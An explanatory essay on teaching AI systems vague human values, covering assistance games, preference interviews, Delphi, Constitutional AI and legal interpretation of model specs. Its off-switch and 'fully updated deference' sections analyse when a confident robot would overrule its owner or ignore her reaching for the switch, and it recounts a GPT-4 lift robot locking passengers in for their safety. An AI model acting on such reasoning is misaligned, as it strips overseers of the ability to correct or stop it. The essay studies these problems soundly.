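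More trials can make the robot's estimate worse. The engineer has to type some number into her rule, so she may pick twelve because it seems as good as any other. But the formula assumes that she tends to choose numbers for the behaviour they produce. If later trials include counters with eleven and thirteen crumbs, the estimate will lean towards her caring about the difference.

An engineer could instead keep every acceptable cutoff, as a supervaluationist would, but she would have to decide which cutoffs are acceptable and stop the robot from eliminating them as evidence comes in.

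We can learn little about such requests from current tests of intent, because the researchers start with a definite intention and then hide it. In one task from AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues replaced an instruction to count the lines in a file with a request for a suitable summary, but still scored the result against the line count. An agent that counted the words might have produced an equally suitable summary, but it would have failed. There is no complete original instruction behind "Tidy the kitchen" to check the result against. The owner may not decide what she thinks of the ten crumbs until she comes home and sees them, or until the robot asks her.

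## Does it help if the system asks?

The household robot opens the fridge and finds a bowl of leftover curry. Going by the owner's habits, there is a 70% chance that she wants it thrown out. If she does, throwing it out is worth 2 points to her, because it frees a shelf. If she doesn't, it costs her 6 points, because the curry was tomorrow's lunch. Leaving the bowl where it is counts as 0. On average, throwing it out is worth

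0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4

so a robot that has to decide by itself leaves the curry alone, and most of the time the owner comes home to a shelf she wanted cleared. If the robot can send her a message first, it throws the curry out only when she says yes:

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4

Asking her is worth 1.4 points, minus the points she loses by being interrupted. If she is in a meeting and would lose 2 points by being interrupted with a message, the robot should leave the curry and not ask.

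A question is valuable only if the answer might change what the robot does. With the same gains and losses, the value of asking varies with the robot's estimate:

| Chance she wants it gone | Throw it out without asking | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | −0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

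The last column shows the gain from asking over the better of the robot's two other options, throwing the curry out or leaving it. The gain is largest at 75%, where those two options are equally good. It is smaller at 50%, where the robot is most uncertain, because leaving the curry is already clearly the safer choice there.

### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a model in which a machine serves a person's goal without being told what that goal is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game with two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a set of numbers, θ, which only the human knows. In the kitchen, θ would include how much the owner minds losing her lunch compared with having a full shelf. Both players know in advance how likely each value of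 θ is, and each sees what the other does.

The robot can't observe θ, so it acts on its current estimate and updates the estimate as it watches. If the robot can ask questions, and an answer would raise the reward by more than asking lowers it, then the best policy includes asking, without anyone having to program that behavior separately.

The robot also learns what the human wants without coming to want the same things. If its owner makes coffee every morning, the robot takes that as evidence that she should have coffee. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, followed literally, would instead produce a robot that tries to get coffee for itself.

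The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach, which can mean acting differently from how she would act alone. In an example from the paper, a human makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.52 to her and a paperclip 0.48. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.04. But a robot that sees two staples learns only that she prefers staples, and if it knew nothing about her tastes beforehand, its best choice is to make 90 staples, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she values the two kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

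So watching someone do her usual tasks, as the robot did in its first month, is not generally the best way to learn from her. She could have taught it more by doing a few things less efficiently.

The model is limited because it assumes that the human knows θ and that θ doesn't change. An assistance game therefore treats all fuzziness in human values as the robot's uncertainty about an exact answer.

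### Why the robot would let her stop it

The calculation for the curry also applies to an off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot can act at once in a way that bypasses human control, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to stop it. For a human who always decides correctly, the advantage of waiting is the smaller of two numbers:

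- the average gain from the cases where the plan is good, here 0.7 × 2 = 1.4
- the average loss avoided in the cases where it is bad, here 0.3 × 6 = 1.8

Waiting is worth 1.4 more than switching off, which is the better alternative, and 1.8 more than acting at once. The paper proves that waiting's advantage over the best alternative is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. For waiting to help, the human's decision has to depend on what the plan is worth to her. The robot would learn nothing from a switch that lightning might trip at random, so it would gain nothing by keeping that switch connected.

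People make mistakes, which weakens the result. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If the robot is 70% sure she wants the curry thrown out, leaving the decision to her is still worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 2 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 6 = 1.08. If it is 99% sure, leaving the decision to her is worth 1.78, less than the 1.92 for throwing the curry out without asking. If she then said no, the robot would, by Bayes' rule, still be about 92% sure that she wanted the curry gone and had misspoken, so it would do better on average by ignoring her.

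Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. That seems right for the car. But the same calculation tells a robot to overrule an adult if it is confident enough, and its confidence may come from a bad model of her. (The paper assumes noisy rationality, under which people make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones, so the robot overrules them less readily when a lot is at stake.)

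### Building a house from somebody else's plan

For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with about ten or twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant moves around the same grid, placing and breaking blocks, and both players earn a point for each correct change and lose a point for each incorrect one.

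PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed here. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The system uses both to simulate possible sequences of moves before it acts.

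It also needs a simulated person to train with. The team compared several, and those that build almost perfectly or with noisy rationality predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. A model that imitates recordings of five real people, combined with some planning, worked best. This is direct evidence that the choice of planner, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, affects how useful the assistant is.

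With that simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3% and saved four actions. Sixteen people then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an experienced human player, in random order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. Several were impressed that when a player corrected the AssistanceZero assistant by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

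The experiment shows that an assistant can handle uncertainty about a goal even when the number of possible goals is enormous. But every player had an exact blueprint on the screen, so no block was a borderline case. The assistant also never asked anything in words and learned only from what people built and broke.

### Do today's assistants ask?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages models from asking questions. Raters usually judge a single reply, and a reply that asks for clarification can look less helpful than one that guesses well. They suggest, but haven't tried, training language models in an assistance game instead, where a simulated user has a task the model isn't told and the model is scored at the end of the whole conversation.

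In AM-Bench, agents finished about as many tasks when nobody mentioned the restrictions as when someone did, so they can't have stopped to ask about them often. This makes sense, since an agent can only ask about a gap it has noticed. Some agents did ask about a missing goal, but nobody answered them, so the test doesn't show how much answers would have helped.

### Choosing what to ask about

A robot that asks about everything annoys people, so it has to choose its questions. Active inverse reward design chose which candidate reward functions to ask about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations instead. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug away from the laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot uses the variation in the demonstrations to work out which features the person neglected, and a language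 model marks features that are probably irrelevant, such as an apple on the table.

The robot then adjusts its starting estimate. It stays confident about the laptop, assumes the apple doesn't matter and treats the distance to people as unknown. It shows the person two paths and asks which is better, choosing the pair for which her answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. These paths will usually differ in how close they come to people. The robot can also tell her what it is unsure about, so she knows what to look at.

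In simulations, this method chose paths that scored 13.0% better than those from standard active learning after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, in one setting after four questions. In a study with 12 people, adjusting the starting estimate and explaining each question each improved the result, and doing both improved it more.

But if the robot's explanation asks the person to think only about distance to people, her answers don't show how much that distance matters compared with the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations rose at first and then fell. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature, and another liked balancing the features herself.

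Merker and colleagues told participants the robot's goals, so the study tested whether people can pass on a preference somebody gave them. It doesn't show that the questions would work for someone who is unsure what she wants. The robot also had the correct list of neglected features throughout, which it wouldn't have in a real kitchen.

A question can also reduce the system's uncertainty without being very useful. A robot might be unable to predict which way its owner likes her mug handles to point, so her answer would be very informative, but she would barely benefit from the robot knowing it.

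### Interviews

Language models can ask open questions, so they can learn about considerations that their designers never listed. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes about which articles they like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. In one version, GPT-4 invented specific cases for the person to judge. In others, it asked yes-or-no questions or open-ended ones. Afterwards, the person judged new cases, and GPT-4 used the interview to predict their answers.

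The study had 388 participants, some of whom wrote a description of their preferences instead of being interviewed. Interviews led to better predictions than these descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also took into account how quickly the system learned. Yes-or-no questions did better than the descriptions in every domain, though the difference for the bread could have been due to chance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing.

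The written descriptions could be incomplete. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu", presumably because they hadn't thought of universities. A specific case can bring out a view that a general question misses. The owner who says she wants bare counters might make an exception for the kettle if the robot asks about it.

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, went further by trying to make people reflect. Their 21 participants watched a simulated farmer move around a grid of four orchards, one of which it owned, and said whether it was behaving respectfully. A language model guessed the basis for each participant's judgment and suggested other things to consider. For example, it might say that the participant seemed to care about trespassing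 and ask whether picking up litter mattered too. It then asked about the cases it was least sure of.

Each participant then labeled 50 new cases. Predictions based on the full dialogue were 68% accurate, compared with 59% for predictions based only on the participant's first explanations. Guessing would score 50%. The full dialogue also contained more of the participant's words, so the improvement may not be due to reflection alone.

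The participants used 12 criteria for respect, and only two of them used the same set. A neural network trained on all 630 of their labels scored 48%, no better than guessing. For a value like respect, asking one person a few good questions can be more useful than collecting hundreds of labels from other people.

The advantage disappeared in a second study, where nine people decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The dialogue again beat the simpler version, 65% to 53%, but networks trained on 30 labels from each person did better than both. They reached 79% when trained separately for each person and 77% when trained on everyone's labels together. These participants agreed with one another more, and the cases were easier to describe as a short list of numbers.

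### Can a question create its own answer?

All of these methods treat an answer as a report of something the person already wanted. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this in the early 1970s with experiments on pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet offered a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If both answers had reported the same existing preference, people would have put the higher price on the bet they chose. This work led to the view that people often construct a preference when asked, and that the form of the question affects what they construct.

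The owner might say yes to "Shall I wipe up those crumbs?" and also yes to "Is the counter all right as it is?" The robot would record a firm preference either way, but which preference would depend on the question it asked.

Something like this seems to have happened in the study of respect. Participants told Blair and colleagues that their definitions changed during the session, partly because of examples and partly because of the system's suggestions. Some began to consider things they had not thought of before. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so the 68% measures agreement with views the system had helped to form. A system could score well on that test by giving every participant the same idea.

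Li and colleagues looked for such an effect and didn't find one. The share of people who said yes to each test case was about the same after an interview as after writing a description. This is evidence against large shifts in one direction, but individual changes in opposite directions would cancel out. The people who wrote descriptions had also just been asked to think about their preferences, so that may have changed their answers too.

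One reply to the objection is that changing one's mind after reflection is often an improvement. Someone who realizes that litter matters to her may have discovered what she already cared about. This is plausible for the person who forgot about universities, and for the owner who would want her medicine left alone however the robot phrased the question. It is less convincing for ten crumbs. The robot can partly tell these cases apart by asking again later in different words, since a settled preference should stay the same. But each check interrupts her again, and a stable answer may only mean that she remembers what she said last time.

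The reply therefore works when the question reminds people of something, but not when it sways their answer. A swayed answer can still be useful as a decision about today's counter, but the robot shouldn't store it as a measurement of her standards.

### What happens when there is nothing left to learn?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, raised a different objection, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. A robot in an assistance game asks and defers because it expects to learn something, and it loses that reason once it has learned all it can. In the table for the curry, the gain from asking shrinks to zero as the estimate approaches 100%. If an interruption subtracts 0.1 points, the robot stops asking when the estimate reaches about 98%.

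The robot can lose its reason to defer to its owner even while it is uncertain what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* notes that a machine that can't learn anything more about its reward function acts exactly as if the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities, were the true reward. Suppose the robot has settled on an 80% chance that the owner wants the curry gone, and expects nothing she does to change that. The average is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4, so it throws the curry out and has no reason to stop if she reaches for the switch.

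If the robot's estimate is correct, this may be harmless. But a robot with a wrong model of the owner can become just as confident, as happened in the tests by Mindermann and colleagues when the true reward wasn't among the candidates. The robot then has the least reason to respect the off switch when people most need it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a partial answer in a footnote to the off-switch paper. Even a robot that knew exactly what its owner valued could be missing a fact that she knows. For example, she may know that a friend is coming to collect the curry. The robot therefore has a reason to listen as long as people know relevant things that it doesn't, and in most kitchens they will for a long time. But this reason gets weaker as machines become better informed, and it doesn't help if the robot wrongly believes that it has all the facts.

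Armstrong replies that a person's values are still fuzzy after we learn everything about her. Even when the engineers know that her hundred simulated copies split 55–45 over the ten crumbs, the machine can keep the blend permanently instead of settling on one precise goal.

This shows that a fully informed machine need not be certain of one exact reward function, but it does less to keep the machine responsive to people. Suppose the 55 copies value leaving the crumbs at 1 point and the 45 value it at −1. The blended value is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so the robot leaves the crumbs every time. It gains nothing by asking, because the weights already reflect how often she would give each answer, and her answer wouldn't change them. Because the blend is permanent, the robot can pursue it over her objections, just as it could a single fixed goal.

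For vagueness to give the robot a lasting reason to defer, the designers would have to add something that an assistance game doesn't contain. They could let the owner's decision settle borderline cases, so that ten crumbs are tidy enough today if she says they are. The robot then couldn't replace asking her with a prediction, because a 55% chance that she would say yes is not a decision. People construct some of their preferences when asked, and under this rule that becomes a reason to ask them. But the robot still has to choose how to word the question, and for ten crumbs the wording may decide the answer.

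## Can a language model apply vague principles written in plain words?

To avoid answering so many questions, the owner might leave the robot a note that says, "Keep the kitchen pleasant, don't waste food, and leave personal things alone." "Pleasant", "waste" and "personal" are as vague as "tidy", but a language model has learned from a lot of text in which people complain about kitchens, argue about leftovers and apologize for touching each other's things. Developers now rely on that knowledge when they write principles in ordinary language and train a model to apply them.

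### What models pick up from text

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained a system called Delphi to predict how people judge everyday situations. They started with a language model that already had some practical common sense and trained it on 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. On new situations, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model that was given no examples.

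Delphi still reached 86.9% when trained on 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000 judgments. The underlying model therefore probably had much of what Delphi needed before it was trained on moral judgments.

Delphi also coped well with context, which is difficult for a reward function with a fixed list of features. It answers that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context and compared how the added details changed Delphi's answers and people's judgments. The two always changed in the same direction, and they agreed 74.5% of the time when the size of the change also had to match. However, the context has to be in the sentence Delphi is given. A kitchen robot, for example, would have to detect a toddler before it could apply any information about toddlers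 and knives.

Delphi's knowledge also reflects the views of particular people. It labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it unclean. Small changes in wording affect its answers too. Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of about 8,000 statements that a group has a certain human right, such as that poor people have the right to own property. When the statements used "should have" instead of "have", the figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the original answers may have reflected how the world treats poor people rather than what they deserve.

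*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticized an early version of Delphi for confusing describing what people judge to be wrong with judging what is wrong. A system that issues verdicts on new cases does the second while claiming only to do the first. This is a serious objection to a machine that gives moral advice. It matters less for the kitchen robot, which is supposed to follow its owner's standard rather than find the correct one. But Delphi learned the standard of American crowdworkers, and the owner's may be different.

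More recent models do well on similar tests without special moral training. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral questions to human annotators and several models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the annotators' majority answer on 88% or 89% of the questions, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

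When annotators or models judged an action to be wrong, the team also asked them to pick the relevant principles from a list of ten, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, two people's choices overlapped by 0.42 on average, and a person's and a model's by 0.35. Machidon and colleagues conclude that a person and a model can reach the same verdict for different moral reasons. This is also true of two people, whose reasons overlapped only slightly more. More strikingly, the three leading models' choices overlapped by 0.69. If many people take advice from these models, they will hear a narrower range of reasons than they would from each other.

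As with the spice jars, a robot's reason for one judgment affects its next one. A robot that leaves the dough alone because it has learned never to move food will also leave a mouldy curry in the fridge. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object to tests of moral competence that mainly check whether a model's verdicts match people's. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities make a similar case in a *Nature* paper. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they argue that current methods fall short of proving moral competence and describe how better tests could.

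### What happens in borderline cases

High average scores come largely from clear cases. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports how Delphi rated spending different amounts on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi rated $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. This is the paradox of the heap with very large steps. Delphi's answer changes somewhere between $15 million and $15 billion, whereas most people would object to a smaller amount.

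People don't judge borderline cases reliably either. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on whether an action would benefit the person described (kappa 0.92), but much less on which action was preferable (kappa 0.32 to 0.36). A model can't match the human answer to that second question because people don't share one.

Offering more choices can help. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a way of reframing the problem to the usual two options. Models' choices exactly matched people's only modestly often, but they matched much more often when people chose a compromise than when people chose one of the original options.

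Recognizing borderline cases would be useful even if models can't settle them, and some of the evidence is encouraging. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) and 13 language models followed the same written instructions to repeat text-sorting tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a passage treats climate change as a security threat. The recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the models tended to disagree with each other on the same texts the researchers disagreed on. Comparing models' answers might therefore be an inexpensive way to find borderline cases.

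*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer that it was hard to say. The models were less certain on questions where the human annotators agreed less. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites older work in which models gave almost deterministic answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars, while people's answers were more evenly spread.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios to five models from different companies. All five gave the same verdict on 79. On the other 21, agreement was close to chance, partly because Madur selected them for disagreement. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. The study is small and did not check how people would judge the same scenarios.

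Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, found much less stability by concentrating on unclear cases. Software that checks an AI agent's actions has to separate conditions that ordinary code can settle from those that need judgment. For example, code can check "keep the logs for 24 months", but deciding whether "the disclosure is adequate" takes judgment. Rhodes asked four models to sort 832 conditions into these two groups.

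The models agreed almost perfectly on which obvious examples code could settle, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance for American brokers, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, and the models erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o classified 41 of them as conditions code could settle, and Llama 3.1 classified 145. No model was consistently the most cautious. On the rules for a working credit agent, GPT-4o wrongly assigned 71% of the judgment calls to code, more than any of the other three models.

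When Rhodes reworded the borderline conditions without changing their meaning, Claude Opus reversed its answer on 33% of them and GPT-4o on 44%. For clear conditions, the figures were 5% and 7%. This may explain why Madur saw so few reversals, since most of Madur's scenarios were probably not borderline for the models.

Rhodes argues that the disagreement is a defect rather than a sign of appropriate humility, because a model that recognized an ambiguous condition would hedge. But the instructions didn't allow hedging, so a model that found a condition unclear still had to give a firm answer. Also, most of the models were old by late 2026, and the answers treated as correct for the regulations came from another language model. The reversals are harder to excuse, because rewording a condition without changing its meaning shouldn't change its label, even if no label is correct.

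This is a problem for any robot that is supposed to act on clear cases and ask about unclear ones, because the models in this study were inconsistent in telling the two apart. Acting only when several models all agree helps somewhat. In Rhodes's tests, when all four models classified a condition in the regulations as one that code could settle, they were right 97% of the time. On the credit agent's rules, they were right only 83% of the time, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

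### Can a concept be exact without a sharp edge?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that a concept can have borderline cases and still be precise, in the way that a statistical cluster is. "Tree" can be precise in this sense even though logs, saplings and petrified trunks are borderline cases. He expects the same of human values.

Suppose that tidy counters have 2 stray objects on average and untidy ones have 10. Each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the two are equally common (the numbers are invented). With 100 labelled counters of each kind, a robot can typically estimate each average to within about 0.2 objects, and with 10,000 to within about 0.02. More data will pin down both clusters as exactly as anyone likes. But the chance that a counter belongs to the tidy cluster still depends on where it lies:

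| Stray objects | Chance that the counter is in the tidy cluster |
|---|---|
| 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 7 | 12% |

The 50% in the third row will stay the same no matter how many kitchens the robot sees. So if Wentworth is right, a model can learn exactly what "tidy" means and still be unable to classify some counters as tidy or untidy.

A critic in the same online discussion replied that this works for bell curves because with enough data we can always tell how to separate them. This isn't true of other shapes. An L-shaped region, for example, can be divided into two rectangles in two ways, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

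An owner's taste could easily have that shape. Suppose she likes a counter if it holds few things or if everything on it is in neat rows. One system may learn this as "bare counters, plus crowded ones that are neat". Another may learn "neat counters, plus messy ones that are nearly bare". They will agree about every counter, but if the owner asks for a tidy garage, one may start throwing things out while the other lines them up. The critic predicted that neural networks trained on different data would often disagree about doubtful cases, and the results from Rhodes look a lot like what the critic predicted.

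The same results also partly support Wentworth's view. Llama agreed with GPT-4o about 39 of the 41 conditions that GPT-4o considered suitable for code. The two models therefore seem to have ranked the conditions in a similar order, from clearly checkable to clearly a matter of judgment, and differed mainly over where to put the cutoff, as we would expect if they had learned the same cluster and that cluster had no definite boundary. But a robot has to either wipe the counter or leave it, and a shared ranking doesn't determine where it should switch.

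### Training a model on written principles

The best-known method for training principles into a model is *Constitutional AI*, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. The constitution is a list of principles in ordinary language. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, set out the steps of its first phase:

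1. Developers train a model to be as helpful as possible, even with bad requests, and collect its answers to prompts that invite harmful ones.
2. A copy of the model criticizes each answer in the light of one principle, chosen at random.
3. The original model revises its answer to meet the criticism.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat several times with new principles.
5. Developers train a new model on the revised answers, together with some ordinary helpful ones.

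In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges which one better fits a randomly chosen principle. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF, with these judgments replacing human comparisons.

Suppose the robot uses the owner's note as its constitution when planning its evening, and it first plans to empty the half-full mug. The critic draws "don't waste food" and flags the plan, so the robot decides to leave the mug where it is. If the next principle is "keep the kitchen pleasant", the critic may flag the cold coffee left on the counter, so the final plan could depend on which principle came last.

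Nobody defines "waste" or "pleasant", so their meaning depends on how the critic interprets the principle. Training then builds that interpretation into the new model. The interpretation is a normative assumption, in the sense used earlier, and it comes from whatever the critic learned from text. *Mind the Gap* (2026) similarly notes that annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion when principles conflict or leave something open.

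*Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI described in December 2024, teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. Developers first show the model requests together with the relevant part of the policy and have it work through how the policy applies. Another model, which can also read the policy, selects the best examples. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Next, they use reinforcement learning, again with a judge that can read the policy. Reasoning before answering lets the model consider the details of a case, which helps when a principle depends on context, but the model still has to interpret the policy's wording.

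The companies' documents differ in how much they leave to judgment. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable and harder to argue a model out of. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and Anthropic worries that training a model to follow a rule where it fits badly could also affect how the model behaves in other situations. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about helping. The constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to create biological weapons. Anthropic uses words like "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary senses, and asks the model to interpret unclear passages in the way that makes the document most coherent.

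OpenAI's *Model Spec* has more of the structure of a legal code. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from a company building on the model, and the company's instructions above the user's. Nobody can override the most important rules, while others are defaults that a company or user may change. The ranking settles many conflicts between people, but fewer conflicts between principles of the same rank. The model also has to use judgment in places, for instance to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions.

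Somebody also has to choose the principles. He and colleagues describe a project in which about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements for a constitution and cast over 38,000 votes on them. Some proposals contradicted each other. One asked for AI that accepts people of every race, age, religion and sexual orientation, and another rejected training on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The organizers kept statements that won enough support across different groups of participants, and so the final text left out much of the disagreement. (The moral graph, another way to gather principles from the public, also records the situations in which people think each one applies.)

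### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers have dealt with vague written rules for much longer than AI developers have. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by unclear cases in which somebody has to decide whether the word applies. He later called this feature of language *open texture*.

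Hart thinks careful drafting can't remove this vagueness, partly because the people who write a rule haven't settled their aims in advance. Those who banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet and were thinking of cars. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, they have to decide for the first time how much quiet they would give up for a child's fun. Likewise, the owner may not have decided what counts as wasting food until the robot finds half a slice of stale toast.

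Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. A military truck that veterans want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial is certainly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the rule was meant to cover it. So looking up the ordinary meaning of "food" won't always be enough for the robot.

He et al. measured how much room for interpretation AI constitutions leave. They adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and asked five openly available models whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the models gave differing verdicts on more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about recognizing a right to equality and the other about wanting only to benefit humanity, the figure was over 85%.

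But unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard. If each judge independently departed from the usual verdict 15% of the time, the five would disagree on about 56% of the conversations. Occasional slips are not enough to explain the results for the two worst rules. It isn't obvious, for example, what an answer about a spreadsheet would have to contain to "recognize" a right to equality.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete 2025 text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* and asked them to check 5,000 answers written by OpenAI's models against it. Claude flagged 48% as problematic, and the other two flagged about 36% each. Pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had flagged answers at random at those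 rates. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42 across the three judges.

Some of the judges' disagreements show where the document was unclear. A parent asked for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one that contained no false statements. o3 judged that the course met the requirement of factual accuracy, but Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated it. In another case, a user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved because the document lets the assistant push back politely on requests that go against a user's interests, while Claude disapproved because the document also lets users transform text that they provide.

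Zhang and colleagues also searched for problems in the *Model Spec* itself. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, and ran them on 12 models. When the five OpenAI models gave very different answers, all five broke the *Model Spec* 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% when their answers were similar. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no compliant answer. For example, a request for risky information may bring the principle of assuming good intentions into conflict with the safety rules. The team designed its requests to be difficult, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary users run into such conflicts.

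### Borrowing remedies from the law

Courts reduce disagreement by adopting rules of interpretation. *Textualism* follows the ordinary meaning of a rule's words, and *purposivism* follows the rule's purpose. He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions based on these theories and on narrower legal maxims, then tested them on the five rules that divided their judges most. The judges usually disagreed less when given one of these instructions. The best instruction depended on the rule. Many instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about benefiting humanity.

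Without instructions, the models tended to read rules broadly, which can have alarming results. In one conversation, GPT-4 played a robot that operates a lift and obeys Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid it to let humans come to harm through inaction. A passenger told it that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple later asked for the lobby, it locked them in the lift for their own safety. A robot with a narrower reading of "harm" might have let them out, but it might also do nothing when a toddler reaches for a knife.

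Legislatures and government agencies can also rewrite an unclear rule. In a study by He and colleagues, one model judged cases under all 12 interpretations while another revised the rule to make the verdicts more alike. This improved consistency too. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying vague instructions increased agreement both among people and between people and models.

But it is easy to get agreement by replacing the principle with a rule about something else. "Leave no more than three objects on the counter" would produce almost perfect agreement about which kitchens comply, but it would bring back the hand-written rule that failed at the start. Nakamura and colleagues describe the same tension in research on texts, where counting a keyword is easy to repeat but often misses the concept the researcher cares about.

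Rhodes saw something similar when the models received a more detailed procedure with worked examples. On the regulations, the models now agreed unanimously on 71 conditions that had divided them, but only 58% of those answers were correct. Always answering "code can settle it" would have been right 75% of the time.

The other main legal remedy is precedent, the practice of deciding new cases in line with earlier ones. He and colleagues discuss it as a model for AI but don't test it. The kitchen robot would keep a record of the owner's decisions and look for the closest match to each new case. Precedent suits context-dependent values well because each decision is tied to the circumstances in which it was made. It also fits Hart's account, since a borderline case gets an answer when somebody decides it.

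It can be hard to decide which earlier case is the closest match. The *Model Spec* contains an example in which the assistant writes a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. Zhang and colleagues treat this as directly comparable to a request for an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, which all the OpenAI models refused. They conclude that the refusals broke the document's guidelines. Someone else could reply that the essay would have to contain false claims and a business plan wouldn't, and the tobacco example doesn't settle whether that difference matters.

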